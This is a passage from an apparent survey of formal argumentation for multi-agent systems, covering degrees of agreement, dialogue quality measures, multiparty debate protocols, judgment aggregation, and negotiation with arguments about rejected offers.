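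A commitment to stability means ignoring some evidence. This does little harm when the only opposing arguments contradict themselves. In the case of the flood and the repairs, however, it means sending the parcel to a bridge that both reports describe as closed. Agents should therefore choose the principle according to how bad it would be to keep holding a wrong conclusion.

### How far agreement can fall

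Kampik and Nieves derive guarantees from these principles. The simplest applies when the topic does not change and every agent has an extension that contains the whole topic. If these extensions meet the condition of a relaxed monotony principle that every agent's semantics satisfies, the three degrees stay at 1. The guarantee covers only arguments that the agents jointly accept. An argument that they all reject can be reinstated once something defeats its attackers, as b is when d is added.

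For weaker agreements, they first claim that the minimal degree should never fall below ⌊|T|/2⌋/|T|, however much the agents disagree. This bound is one half for a topic of even size and less for an odd one. It is right for two agents, because a proposal can give each of them half of what they dispute. In the bridge example, if the topic is whatever P and O have uttered, the minimal degree equals the bound after each of the first three moves. It is 0, then 1/2, then 1/3, although the agents contradict each other on every argument throughout.

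The floor also holds for three agents. At most one agent dissents from the majority verdict on each argument, so at most one can dissent on more than half of the arguments. If the group follows the majority except on the excess arguments, where it adopts that agent's verdict, no agent loses on more than half of the total, rounded up.

With four agents it fails. Let x and x′ attack each other, let y and y′ attack each other, and let the topic be {x, y}. Four agents have value rankings that settle the two pairs in all four possible ways:

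| Proposal | Accepts x and y | Accepts x only | Accepts y only | Accepts neither | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| y | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Every proposal is the exact opposite of at least one agent's position, so the minimal degree is 0, not 1/2. The lemma places no limit on the number of agents, but its proof covers only two agents with opposite positions.

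The same error affects their limit on how far the minimal degree can drop, which is 1 minus the floor. Suppose the framework at first contains only x and y, with no attacks, so all four agents accept both and agreement is complete. Adding x′ and y′ is a normal expansion that lowers the minimal degree from 1 to 0, but the claimed maximum drop for this topic is 1/2.

A further result is meant to tighten the limit when the agents already accept some of the topic in common. If k topic arguments have that status, and all the extensions meet the condition of a principle that every agent's semantics satisfies, the claimed limit on the fall is

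1 − (⌊|T′|/2⌋ + k) / |T′|,

where T′ is the topic after the expansion. This becomes negative once k exceeds half the topic (rounded up), which is impossible for a limit on an absolute difference. The formula counts the agreed arguments in addition to the half that any compromise already secures, so it counts some of them twice.

The limit can be repaired. A proposal can include the k agreed arguments and split the rest, which for two or three agents secures k + ⌊(|T′| − k)/2⌋ matching verdicts for everybody. With more agents, only the k agreed arguments are certain. For a topic of four arguments the limits on the fall are:

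| Jointly accepted arguments | Limit as printed | Two or three agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The printed formula gives values that are too low even before they turn negative. With two jointly accepted arguments, it implies that agreement cannot fall. But if two agents start out undecided about the other two arguments, and new evidence leads one to accept both while the other stays undecided, the minimal degree falls from 1 to 3/4.

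The corrected limits still support the intuition behind the result, that an agreement is safer when more of it consists of arguments everyone accepts. However, the guarantees are much weaker for a large group than for a pair.

### Agreement in random disputes

A worst case may be rare, so Kampik and Nieves also ran simulations in which three agents with different values shared a random framework. Each framework began with one to ten arguments, and each argument had up to three possible attacks, each included with a 50% chance. Every argument had its own value and a 50% chance of belonging to the topic. Each agent received five preferences, chosen to cancel attacks so that the preferences could affect the result. The program then added 1 to 15 arguments that attacked others but were not attacked by the old ones. It repeated this 30 times for each number of added arguments.

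The median degree changed the least and the minimal degree the most. Changes were larger when new arguments could join the topic than when the topic stayed fixed. The number of new arguments made no clear difference, though with a fixed topic, adding more may have disturbed the agreement less. Kampik and Nieves conclude that "disagree and commit" may be workable, but that there is no guarantee every agent will stay satisfied.

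The median degree stays steady partly because its range is narrow with three agents. At least two of them always give the same verdict on an argument, so the majority verdict guarantees a mean degree of at least 2/3. Similar reasoning shows that the median degree cannot fall below 1/2, whereas the minimal degree can reach 0 when the topic has one argument. Kampik and Nieves also plotted each change as a fraction of the distance to 0 or 1, but this doesn't correct for the median's narrower range. In a test with more agents, the median could fall further.

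In a second experiment, they removed one value at random from frameworks of 5 to 20 arguments, choosing only values that belonged to attacked arguments. The average effect on agreement was typically no more than 10% of the largest possible effect and never above 20%. When the topic stayed small, removing a value had less effect in larger frameworks. Since each value belonged to only one argument, the experiment is weak evidence about disputes like the one over income tax, where many arguments share a value.

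### Agreement on ranked goals

Some dialogues have several goals, not all of which the participants need to achieve. In Nieves (2019), *Approximating agreements in formal argumentation dialogues*, two transplant coordinators disagree about an organ whose donor had endocarditis, an infection of the heart. One argues that the recipient could catch the infection. The other replies that the organ works well and that antibiotics after the operation could prevent infection.

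Nieves gives the dialogue three goals. The recipient should stay alive, the donor should be healthy, and the organ should be safe or, failing that, carry a disease that doctors can manage. The last goal is an ordered disjunction, a list of options from best to worst. Its satisfaction degree is the position of the best option that holds, so 1 is better than 2. If the argument for antibiotics stands, the dialogue meets this goal to degree 2.

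The degrees depend on the rules the agents have disclosed, so they can change with every utterance. In an example from Nieves, the goals are "p, or failing that q" and "r". The first agent argues that p holds unless r does. Nothing yet supports r, so p holds, which meets the first goal to degree 1 and leaves the second unmet. The second agent replies that q holds and that r follows from q. This defeats the argument for p, so the first goal is now met only to degree 2, but the second goal is also met.

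Whether the reply brought the dialogue closer to agreement depends on which goals count. Nieves therefore computes the degrees for different subsets of the goals and arranges the results in a lattice, an order in which some pairs may be incomparable but any two have a nearest common point above and below. Unlike a single number between 0 and 1, the lattice can show whether dropping one goal would allow better agreement on the others. Insisting on a healthy donor rules out this organ for the coordinators, but they could still meet the other two goals if they dropped that one.

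### Measures of a whole dialogue

An outside observer can also score a finished dialogue. Researchers have proposed measures of how strong the arguments were, how each agent behaved, and how useful the moves were. An agent's behaviour includes coherence (whether it contradicts itself), aggressiveness (how many of its arguments attack the other side's) and the novelty of what it says. In the bridge dispute, one of P's two arguments attacks O's, while both of O's attack P's. O is therefore twice as aggressive as P, but O is also right, so a designer shouldn't treat a high aggressiveness score as bad conduct.

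*Extracting the Core of a Persuasion Dialog to Evaluate Its Quality* (Amgoud and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2009) focuses on conciseness. A dialogue is concise if every move is relevant and useful for reaching its outcome. Amgoud and Dupin de Saint-Cyr compute an "ideal" version of any persuasion dialogue that is concise and reaches the same outcome, and they judge the original by how close it is to this version.

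Conciseness depends on which moves count as useful. If P had added that the parcel is light, the remark could be cut without loss. But a and b alone are enough to reject a, so a test based only on the outcome would also cut c and d, and P would never learn why its reply about the expiry date failed. Conciseness is a better guide when the ideal version must keep every objection that a reasonable participant would raise.

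Other measures use Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For possible moves with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 when an agent has only one sensible move and 2 when four moves are equally likely. An observer can average the entropy over the moves of a dialogue, or apply the formula to all the dialogues that could have taken place. The results can differ widely. If the first of ten moves is equally likely to be either of two options and the rest are forced, the average is 0.1 bits per move, but the entropy over the two possible dialogues is 1 bit.

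Researchers have applied such measures to bargaining, along with a score for how far the agents' dialogue was from the best one they could have had if each had known the other's knowledge base. Entropy measures how sure the agents are, not whether they are correct. P, for example, would be quite sure of its first move in the parcel dispute.

### Choosing the next protocol

*Harmonization of conflicting medical opinions using argumentation protocols and textual entailment* (Groza and Nagy, 2016) uses a measure taken during a dialogue to choose among three protocols. Its two agents represent medical experts who have read different papers about Parkinson's disease. Each agent trains a classifier on its own 56 pairs of texts and hypotheses. The classifier labels a new hypothesis as entailed, contradicted or unknown, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

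If the two labels match, the agents are in agreement. If exactly one is "unknown", they are in disagreement. If one is "entailed" and the other "contradicted", they are in conflict. Fuzzy rules, which allow a value to belong partly to several categories, use the confidences to grade the situation as weak, medium or strong. In one example, confidences of 0.85 and 0.45 that the same hypothesis is entailed count as strong and medium entailment, which together make a medium agreement.

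Each situation has its own protocol:

- In an agreement, the dialogue ends if the agreement is strong. Otherwise the agents share some of their best evidence.
- In a disagreement, the agent with an opinion sends relevant texts, and the other retrains and reconsiders. It can challenge the sender up to twice. The sender decides how much to share and can link the amount to the degree of disagreement.
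- In a conflict, there are three rounds, and both agents must share the same number of examples in each, because Groza and Nagy expect them to be more self-interested.

All three end with each agent declaring its final opinion. Of the ten hypotheses the agents discussed, six stayed at medium agreement throughout, and the other four went as follows.

| Hypothesis | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Before | After |
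|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria is an infectious cause of parkinsonism | entailed, 0.52 | entailed, 0.30 | weak agreement | medium agreement |
| Hallucination is a long-term complication of medication | entailed, 0.50 | unknown, 0.33 | weak disagreement | weak agreement |
| Polio is an infectious cause of parkinsonism | unknown, 0.54 | contradicted, 0.45 | medium disagreement | medium disagreement |
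| Hypomimia (reduced facial expression) is a motor feature of Parkinson's disease | contradicted, 0.41 | entailed, 0.68 | medium conflict | weak conflict |

The number of hypotheses the agents agreed on rose from seven to eight, disagreements fell from two to one, and the single conflict remained. The test was too small, with ten hypotheses and one pair of agents, to show that matching the protocol to the situation helps, and it included no comparison with using one protocol throughout.

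The agreement score also combines very different situations. In three of the seven initial agreements, both agents answered "unknown". In two more, both classified the hypothesis as contradicted, although the program had generated every hypothesis from the agents' shared medical ontology, a formal description of the field. Both agents supported the hypothesis in only two of the seven. The classifier was right about 70% of the time, so matching answers are weak evidence that the answers are correct.

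In the dispute about hypomimia, the dialogue's result also differed from its measured conflict. Agent 2 declared that it had won and agent 1 that it had lost, yet agent 1 still held, with less confidence, that the evidence contradicted the hypothesis. A system would close the case if it relied on the declarations but continue if it relied on the measure.

### Deciding when to stop

Each further exchange takes time and sometimes reveals private data. Groza and Nagy propose that mediation is worthwhile if the improvement in the level of agreement exceeds the total price of the examples exchanged plus the time spent on messages. To apply this test, a designer has to put a value on changes such as turning a medium conflict into a weak one, and Groza and Nagy don't suggest any figures.

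*Toward Consistent Agreement Approximation in Abstract Argumentation and Beyond* (Kampik and Nieves, 2021) presents an earlier version of the degrees of agreement, with a similar purpose. A group computes its degree of agreement to decide whether to deliberate further. Members can also take a low degree as a warning to be careful in later decisions that depend on the same issue.

Groza and Nagy expect each move to change the degree of conflict, so that the current degree shows how well a protocol is working. The bridge dispute is a counterexample, because the conflict stays at its maximum for three moves. A rule that ended the dialogue after two moves without improvement, or after three moves in total, would stop it after argument c. At that point argument a stands on the public record, so the parcel would be sent to a closed bridge.

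Waiting for the measured conflict to reach 0 works in this dispute but isn't safe in general, because agents can be at distance 0 when they share a mistake. In the variation with the three-tonne limit, P and O agreed to use the bridge just before O mentioned the weight of the van.

Whether to stop the dialogue therefore depends less on the size of the conflict than on whether any participant still has a move that could change the status of the topic. After c, O has such a move, and a referee can ask for it before closing the dialogue, though nothing forces O to answer truthfully.

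Agents can limit the damage by agreeing in advance when to reopen the matter. A natural rule, based on weak cautious monotony, is to keep the agreement until a new argument attacks something the agents have accepted. If P and O stop after c and O mentions the renewal an hour later, d attacks c and the rule reopens the dispute, which helps only if the parcel has not already left.

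## Protocols for more than two agents

When P and O argue about the bridge, they take turns, and O opposes whatever P supports. Neither arrangement works unchanged with a third agent, which may side with P about the closure notice and with O about the route. A rule that the losing side moves next also doesn't determine which of two losing agents speaks first. If the three never agree, somebody has to decide what counts as the group's view. The group could merge the agents' frameworks, vote on each argument's label, or hold a public debate, and these methods can give different answers. In *Social Argumentation Systems*, Bikakis, Flouris and colleagues (2025) mention a study of 52 semantics for frameworks whose arguments belong to particular agents.

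The simplest turn orders are a round robin, where agents speak one after another, and simultaneous rounds, where no agent sees the others' contributions until the round ends. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses both with language models, and *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that 47% of such systems use simultaneous rounds. In an arrangement from *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026), a judge ranks the agents, reorders the speakers and silences the lowest-ranked one.

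### A shared board with two camps

In *On the Outcomes of Multiparty Persuasion*, Bonzon and Maudet (2011) simplify turn-taking by sorting any number of agents into two camps. All the agents know the same arguments, use grounded semantics and care about a single argument, the issue. They disagree about which arguments attack which, perhaps because they rank values differently, so each has a private framework. A central authority, which never sees these frameworks, asks each agent whether it accepts the issue and assigns the agent to the camp for (PRO) or against (CON).

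The debate takes place on a shared board that at first contains only the issue, and CON moves first. A move either asserts an attack on an argument already on the board, possibly from a new argument, or contradicts an attack already there. An attack holds only if more agents have asserted it than contradicted it, so a tie cancels it. Every move must be relevant, which for PRO means putting the issue into the board's grounded extension and for CON means taking it out.

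Members of a camp submit moves without coordinating. The authority plays the first relevant move it receives (or a random one) and passes the turn to the other camp. The debate stops when the camp whose turn it is has no relevant move. This must happen eventually because no agent may repeat a move.

### Merging frameworks by majority

Bonzon and Maudet compare the result with what the group would get by merging its agents' frameworks. The merged framework keeps an attack if more agents recognise it than do not. This minimises the total number of attacks one would have to add to or delete from the agents' own frameworks to match it.

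The merged view can be surprising. In this example, based on one of theirs, three agents consider sending a parcel over a bridge (z). A driver says the bridge is closed (y), while the traffic service says it is open but has long delays (x).

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x attacks y | yes | yes | no | yes |
| y attacks z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x attacks z | yes | no | no | no |
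| Accepted arguments | x | x, z | x, y | x, z |

Two of the three agents reject z, yet the merged framework accepts it. Agent 1 rejects the bridge because of the delays and agent 3 because it believes the driver, but a majority disagrees with each reason. Bonzon and Maudet note that a vote on the conclusions alone would ignore the attacks that lead to them.

The debate on the board goes the other way:

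| Move | Agent | Camp | Content | Is z accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | CON | asserts that x attacks z | no |
| 2 | 2 | PRO | contradicts this | yes |
| 3 | 3 | CON | asserts that y attacks z | no |
| 4 | 2 | PRO | asserts that x attacks y | yes |
| 5 | 3 | CON | contradicts this | no |

Agent 2 has no relevant move left, so the debate ends with z rejected, as it would under any other order of moves. Agent 1 also thinks that x attacks y and could have restored the majority for that attack, but doing so would have helped the plan it opposes.

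The side with more agents does not always win. In another of their examples, two agents oppose the issue, but each recognises only its own objection. The single supporter wins by contradicting whichever objection appears, and this is also the merged result.

### When the result depends on who speaks first

According to Bonzon and Maudet, some order of moves leads the debate to the merged outcome if no camp can both establish and block the same attack. A camp can establish an attack if its members who recognise it outnumber the other camp's members who don't. It can block an attack if it has at least as many members who don't recognise it as the other camp has members who do. In the parcel example, CON can both establish and block x's attack on y, because agent 1 recognises it and agent 3 doesn't.

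The condition does not guarantee the merged outcome, because other orders of moves may lead to a different one. Some debates are open, meaning that either camp can win. In an example with three agents against z (CON) and two in favour (PRO), v and w can both attack z, w can attack v, and u can attack w. If CON opens with w's attack on z, PRO replies that u attacks w, CON cancels that reply, and z is out. If CON opens with v's attack on z, PRO replies that w attacks v, and CON answers that u attacks w. PRO then cancels v's attack on z. To win, CON would have to cancel u's attack on w and then assert w's attack on z. Neither move changes z's status by itself, so the relevance rule forbids both, and CON loses because it asserted u's attack on w earlier.

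A natural remedy for lost majorities is to let agents reinforce an attack that already holds. Bonzon and Maudet prove that reinforcement never lets a camp reach an outcome it could not have reached otherwise, and that it can make the camp lose. In their example, two PRO agents assert an attack on an argument that counts against the issue, but that argument later becomes one of the issue's defenders. PRO loses because a single contradiction, which would have cancelled one assertion, cannot cancel two.

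### Debates with graded strength

Dividing agents into camps makes less sense when each agent gives the issue a numerical strength. An agent that gives it 0.5 will argue against it while its public value is 0.9 and for it when that value falls to 0.2. Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet study such debates in *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2022). Their agents agree on which arguments attack which, but they know different arguments. An argument's strength is 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths), so an unattacked argument has strength 1 and one with a single unattacked attacker has strength 0.5.

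Each agent's opinion is the strength of the issue in its private graph, and each agent has a comfort zone around that opinion. If the public value lies outside the zone, the agent may play any argument that would bring the value closer to its opinion. If the value lies inside the zone, the agent may play only arguments that keep the value there. An agent with several options chooses at random. All agents play at once, and the debate ends when no agent has a move.

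After each round, agents may learn arguments they did not know, which changes their opinions. An agent is more likely to learn an argument that moved the public value towards its opinion than one that moved it away, in imitation of confirmation bias.

In one of the paper's examples, arguments j and k attack the issue, and m and n attack j. Agent 1 knows j, m and n, and agent 2 knows k and n. Each agent's comfort zone extends 0.05 on either side of its opinion.

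| Round | Arguments played | Public value | Agent 1's opinion | Agent 2's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | j by agent 1, k by agent 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 2 | n by both | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 3 | m by agent 1 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

In round 1, either argument alone would have brought the value to 0.5. Because the agents played simultaneously, it fell below both opinions. Agent 2 then learned j, which lowered its opinion to 0.4, and in round 2 it defended the issue it had just attacked. Agent 1 learned nothing and ended 0.32 away from the result. (By the paper's own definition, j was unwelcome to agent 2, which had a 0.3 chance of learning it. The example uses the higher chance for welcome arguments, 0.7.)

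Agents' opinions can move apart as they learn each other's arguments. Suppose one agent knows two attackers of the issue and a counterargument to each, while another knows only one of those attackers and neither counterargument. Both give the issue a strength of 0.5. If the second agent learns the counterargument to its attacker, its opinion rises to 0.67 while the first agent's stays at 0.5, although their argument graphs have become more alike.

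Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues simulated debates between seven agents about random trees of 20 arguments, with 1,000 debates for each hypothesis. They repeated the tests with a protocol in which agents vote for the arguments they know and against those they do not. An argument's weight ranges from about 0.08 if all agents vote against it to 0.92 if all vote for it. The table gives correlations, where 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

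| As this increases | this changes | Without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| chance of learning | distance between the result and the merged value | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| size of comfort zone | number of comfortable agents | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| chance of learning | average distance between the result and agents' opinions | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| number of agents with identical starting knowledge | their average distance from the result | −0.29 | −0.24 |
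| arguments an agent knows at the start | its distance from the result | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| chance of learning | spread of final opinions | −0.67 | −0.62 |

The merged value here is the issue's strength when each argument's weight depends on how many agents know it. Agents willing to learn end up closer to the result and to each other. The comfort zone's effect is partly true by definition, because a wider zone makes more results count as comfortable. The two figures for starting knowledge agree to five decimal places, which suggests that one is a copying error.

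Being in a larger group helps agents little. Without votes, ten agents who know the same argument can add it only once, so an ignorant group has no more influence than a single ignorant agent. Votes should have changed this, but the correlation between group size and influence became slightly weaker when they were added.

Votes also removed the link between learning and the merged value. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues suggest that two weighted graphs may not converge as well as a weighted and an unweighted one. Votes may also leave less to gain from learning. In the example above, the voting protocol ends exactly at the merged value of 0.53, though now neither agent is comfortable.

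### Voting on labels

Agents that share a whole framework and differ only in how they label it could combine their views without debate by voting on each argument. However, Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014) show in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* that the winning labels may not form a complete labelling.

The five-argument framework used earlier to compare distances shows how this happens. Let z be the plan to use the bridge. Argument w, that the bridge is closed, and argument x, that the van is too heavy, both attack z. Argument v, that the bridge is open, conflicts with w, and argument y, that the van is light enough, conflicts with x.

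| | v | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | out | in | out | in | out |
| Agent 2 | in | out | in | out | out |
| Agent 3 | in | out | out | in | in |
| Majority | in | out | out | in | out |

Each agent's labelling is legal, but taking the majority label for each argument produces an illegal one. It labels the plan and both objections to it out, yet an argument must be in if all its attackers are out. Merging the agents' frameworks cannot help, because all three agents already have the same one.

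Awad and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy certain minimal conditions of fairness and consistency together, so the problem is not limited to this voting rule. They also identify restrictions on the graph under which plurality voting works. In the three-argument example, any one label determines the other two, so the vote gives a complete labelling unless there is a tie.

*Judgment aggregation* of this kind can also start from what nobody disputes. Caminada and Gabriella Pigozzi proposed three operators that never accept an argument that a member rejects, or reject one that a member accepts:

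- The sceptical operator keeps a label of in or out only if all the agents gave it, and makes everything else undecided. It then withdraws any label that the remaining ones do not justify.
- The credulous operator keeps such a label if at least one agent gave it and none gave the opposite, and then withdraws unjustified labels in the same way.
- The super-credulous operator extends the credulous result to the smallest complete labelling that contains it.

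Suppose only agents 1 and 2 vote, and they agree only that z is out. The sceptical operator withdraws that label too, because the group has accepted neither objection to the plan.

*Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* examines whether these results are good for the agents and whether an agent can benefit from lying. It assumes that agents prefer results closer to their own labelling, as measured by the distances described earlier. A result is Pareto optimal if no permitted alternative is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. An operator is strategy-proof if no agent can get a result it prefers by submitting a false labelling.

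Some agents in the study compare results by counting disagreements. Others prefer one result to another only if its disagreements are a subset of the other's. The answers below are the same whether agents count arguments or issues, but they can depend on whether the label "undecided" is treated as lying between "in" and "out".

| How agents compare results | Sceptical: Pareto optimal | Sceptical: strategy-proof | Other two: Pareto optimal | Other two: strategy-proof |
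|---|---|---|---|---|
| by subsets, all labels equally far apart | yes | no, but lies help others | yes | no |
| by subsets, undecided in the middle | yes | yes | yes | no |
| by counting, all labels equally far apart | yes | no, but lies help others | no | no |
| by counting, undecided in the middle | yes | no, but lies help others | no | no |

The sceptical operator does well on Pareto optimality partly because the permitted alternatives are restricted. They are the admissible labellings that accept or reject an argument only if every agent does the same, and the operator returns the largest of these. Any other permitted labelling leaves undecided some argument on which the sceptical result matches every agent, so no agent prefers it. This holds even if the agents compare results in different ways.

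The one "yes" for strategy-proofness follows from the same fact. To benefit from lying, an agent would have to produce a result that never contradicts its true labelling and matches more of it than the honest result does. That result would also stay within what the other agents said, so it would be one of the permitted alternatives, all of which the honest result already contains.

In the other cases, an agent can benefit from lying. Agent 1 could pretend to agree with agent 2 that the van is too heavy, while still saying that the bridge is closed. Both agents then label x in, y out and z out, and the group rejects the plan. Agent 1's Hamming distance from the result falls from 5 to 4, and agent 2's falls from 5 to 2. The paper calls such lies benevolent because they harm no other agent and help at least one. With the credulous operators, lies can harm other agents.

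A benevolent lie is harmless only in terms of the agents' preferences. In this example, the group now accepts that the van is too heavy, although agent 1 does not believe it, and anyone who relies on that conclusion for another delivery will be misled.

### When agents may not reveal everything

The protocols above let agents disclose any argument that helps them, but an argument may contain information that an agent wants to keep private. *Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two passengers, Belle and Cadence, who both want a priority seat. They share a graph in which being older is a reason to have the seat and having a worse health condition outweighs it. To claim that she may be older, Belle has to reveal her age. Cadence can then check the claim against her own age and either answer by revealing that she is older, or move on to health and reveal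 her condition.

Each disclosure has a privacy cost, and each agent has a fixed budget. A dispute can therefore end because the loser has no arguments left, or because using a remaining argument would exceed its budget. In the second case, the loser gives way without being convinced. Raymond and colleagues call this subjective unfairness, since the outcome looks wrong given what the loser knows. An outcome is objectively unfair if it differs from the one that full information would have produced. An outcome can be subjectively unfair without being objectively unfair, because the loser's unused argument might have failed against something the winner never had to reveal.

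In the first experiment, populations of 50 agents settled their conflicts in pairs. Each random graph had one claim, 49 features on which agents could compare themselves, and about 400 attacks. Disclosures cost between 1 and 20, and budgets ran from 0 to 59. Agents chose replies in one of four ways: at random, by lowest cost, by most arguments attacked (offensive), or by fewest attackers (defensive). Raymond and colleagues averaged the results for each over 1,900 graphs.

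With almost no budget, all four strategies did about equally badly. As budgets grew, subjective unfairness fell to zero for every strategy, and the defensive one was best throughout. It also came closest to the fair order of precedence in the whole population, though no strategy reached that order even with large budgets. Raymond and colleagues attribute this shortfall mainly to their standard of fairness, under which a claim fails if even one objection survives. A dispute follows only one line of argument, so that objection can go unraised. In a further test without budgets, covering about 10 million dialogues, the defensive strategy also gave up the least privacy.

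The second experiment simulated 16 speedboats, eight from each end of a 20 km channel, which had to settle who had right of way. They could cite 13 properties, from the age of the vessel (cost 4) to an undercover mission (cost 20). More sensitive facts took longer to clear for release, so a dialogue with a higher total cost delayed the losing boat's turn. The loser began to give way at 1,000 metres if the two boats used none of their combined budget of 60, at 550 metres if they used half, and at 100 metres if they used it all.

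In 100 simulations per strategy, always choosing the least sensitive reply was the worst strategy by every measure of comfort and fairness. The strongest arguments were also the most sensitive, so boats that began with less sensitive ones revealed more private information in total before reaching a decision. The offensive and defensive strategies performed about equally well and almost eliminated subjective unfairness. Both choose a reply by its place in the shared graph, which an agent can see without knowing anything private about its opponent. The simulation assumes that boats never lie about their properties, although a false claim to be on an undercover mission would be hard to check.

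## Conflicts over goals, resources and joint plans

The speedboats shared a graph that ranked their claims, so an exchange of true facts could decide which boat went first. Agents often want the same thing but have no such ranking. Suppose P and O each have a parcel due at noon, but there is only one van. Each argues that it should have the van because its parcel is due at noon. Both premises are true, and neither agent lacks information. The two arguments attack each other, as A and B do in the three-argument example. Each agent can show that its position is reasonable, but that does not decide who gets the van.

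Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009), in *Dialogue games that agents play within a society*, call a conflict over goals or resources a conflict of interest. They contrast it with a conflict of opinion, which arises because agents have different information. Persuasion can end a conflict of opinion, but a conflict of interest needs a deal, which may leave both claims as sound as before. Joint plans usually involve both kinds of conflict. Kok, Meyer and colleagues point out in *A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* that an action is never true or false, only more or less suitable. Winning an argument about the facts may therefore leave several actions open.

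### What a reason adds to a refusal

The simplest way to reach a deal is to exchange offers. In an example from *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands et al., 2010), a customer wants to hire a car for four days and will pay at most 250 dollars, while the dealer will not accept less than 300. They start at 150 and 400 and make concessions, but they cannot agree because no price suits both, and they give up.

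In another version, the dealer asks what the car is for. The customer wants to attend a conference in Sydney, the dealer replies that flying would be cheaper, and they agree on a plane ticket for 250 dollars. If the dealer would earn 100 dollars from either the ticket or a 400-dollar car hire, it makes its full profit without conceding anything. The customer had overestimated the price of flights, and exchanging offers for cars would not have corrected that mistake.

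Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum explain in *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* why such questions can work. Agents adopt preferences to pursue goals, so an agent that knows another's goal may be able to change the other's preferences. If P explains that its parcel only has to reach a nearby office, O can suggest a bicycle courier and keep the van.

Agents could instead disclose all their preferences before negotiating. Pasquier and colleagues object that this takes a lot of communication and weakens an agent's position, since a dealer who knows that the customer will pay 250 dollars has little reason to ask for less. Explaining the purpose of a request reveals less but can still weaken the agent's position. For example, a dealer who learns the date of the conference knows that the customer cannot wait for a better price.

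Other arguments change the consequences of accepting or refusing an offer. In *Measuring the Strength of Threats, Rewards, and Appeals in Persuasive Negotiation Dialogues*, Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and Tacla describe a passenger who missed a flight because of a schedule change and wants a full refund, while the airline offers 20%. The passenger can threaten legal action, and the airline can offer 10,000 air miles for accepting the 20%. Either argument could end the dispute without changing anyone's mind about what the airline owes.

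Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues estimate the strength of such a move from the importance of the goal it affects, how close the other agent is to achieving that goal, and the speaker's credibility. In their simulations, agents that used this measure reached agreement in 66% of encounters, compared with 60% for agents that considered only importance. The comparison favors the new measure because the simulation made the other agent give in whenever only the proposer was credible, which happens in about 16% of encounters with these settings. Both groups used threats and rewards, so the experiment does not show whether arguing is better than bargaining without arguments.

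### Arguing about a rejected offer

A reason for refusing can be wrong, and a protocol can let the other agent dispute it. van Veenen and Prakken, in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, combine Prakken's persuasion protocol with an earlier bargaining protocol by Wooldridge and Parsons. An offer assigns values to issues such as brand and price, and a request can leave these values open. The negotiation moves have the following replies:

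| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| request | offer, withdraw | none |
| offer x | a different offer, reject x, withdraw | accept x |
| reject x | a different offer, why-reject x, withdraw | none |
| why-reject x | claim "not x", withdraw | none |

Accepting an offer or withdrawing ends the negotiation. The new move is "why-reject". An agent that answers it with a claim switches the dialogue into persuasion, where the usual moves (why, argue, concede and retract) apply. Three rules connect the two parts:

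- Agents cannot make a negotiation move while any persuasion move is legal, so they have to finish the argument first.
- A negotiation move must reply to the most recent move that the agent can still answer.
- A new offer must be consistent with the commitments of both agents.

Under the third rule, the result of the argument affects which offers are legal when bargaining resumes. If the agent that refused can defend its reason, it remains committed to that reason, and offers that conflict with it become illegal. If the agent has to retract the reason, those offers are legal again.

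In van Veenen and Prakken's example, Paul wants to buy a car from Olga. The last column shows whether his rejection of her first offer currently stands.

| Move | Replies to | Content | Rejection stands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | none | request: a car, with brand and price open | |
| O2 | P1 | offer: a Peugeot for 10,000 | |
| P3 | O2 | reject this offer | yes |
| O4 | P3 | why-reject | no |
| P5 | O4 | claim: not a Peugeot for 10,000 | yes |
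| O6 | P5 | why? | no |
| P7 | O6 | argue: a Peugeot is French, and he does not want a French car | yes |
| O8 | P7 | why no French car? | no |
| P9 | O8 | argue: French cars are unsafe, and having an unsafe car is usually bad | yes |
| O10 | P9 | why are they unsafe? | no |
| P11 | O10 | argue: the magazine Mycar says so, and it is an expert on cars | yes |
| O12 | P11 | argue: Mycar is German, and German magazines are usually biased against French cars | no |
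| P13 | O12 | concede that Mycar is German | no |
| P14 | O12 | concede that German magazines are usually biased | no |
| P15 | O12 | argue: Mycar has a very high reputation, and such magazines are usually unbiased | yes |
| O16 | P15 | why does it have a high reputation? | no |
| P17 | O8 | retract "no French car" | no |
| P18 | O6 | retract "not a Peugeot for 10,000" | no |

Paul can concede both premises of O12 and still argue against its conclusion, because "usually" allows exceptions. After O16 he has no evidence for the magazine's reputation, so he retracts his objection to French cars and then his main claim. Since he has surrendered to O6, no further argument can restore that claim, and the bargaining resumes. Van Veenen and Prakken write that Olga moves next, but their rules require the agent that lost the argument, here Paul, to withdraw or answer the rejected offer with a counteroffer.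 Olga could later offer another French car, or the Peugeot at a lower price.

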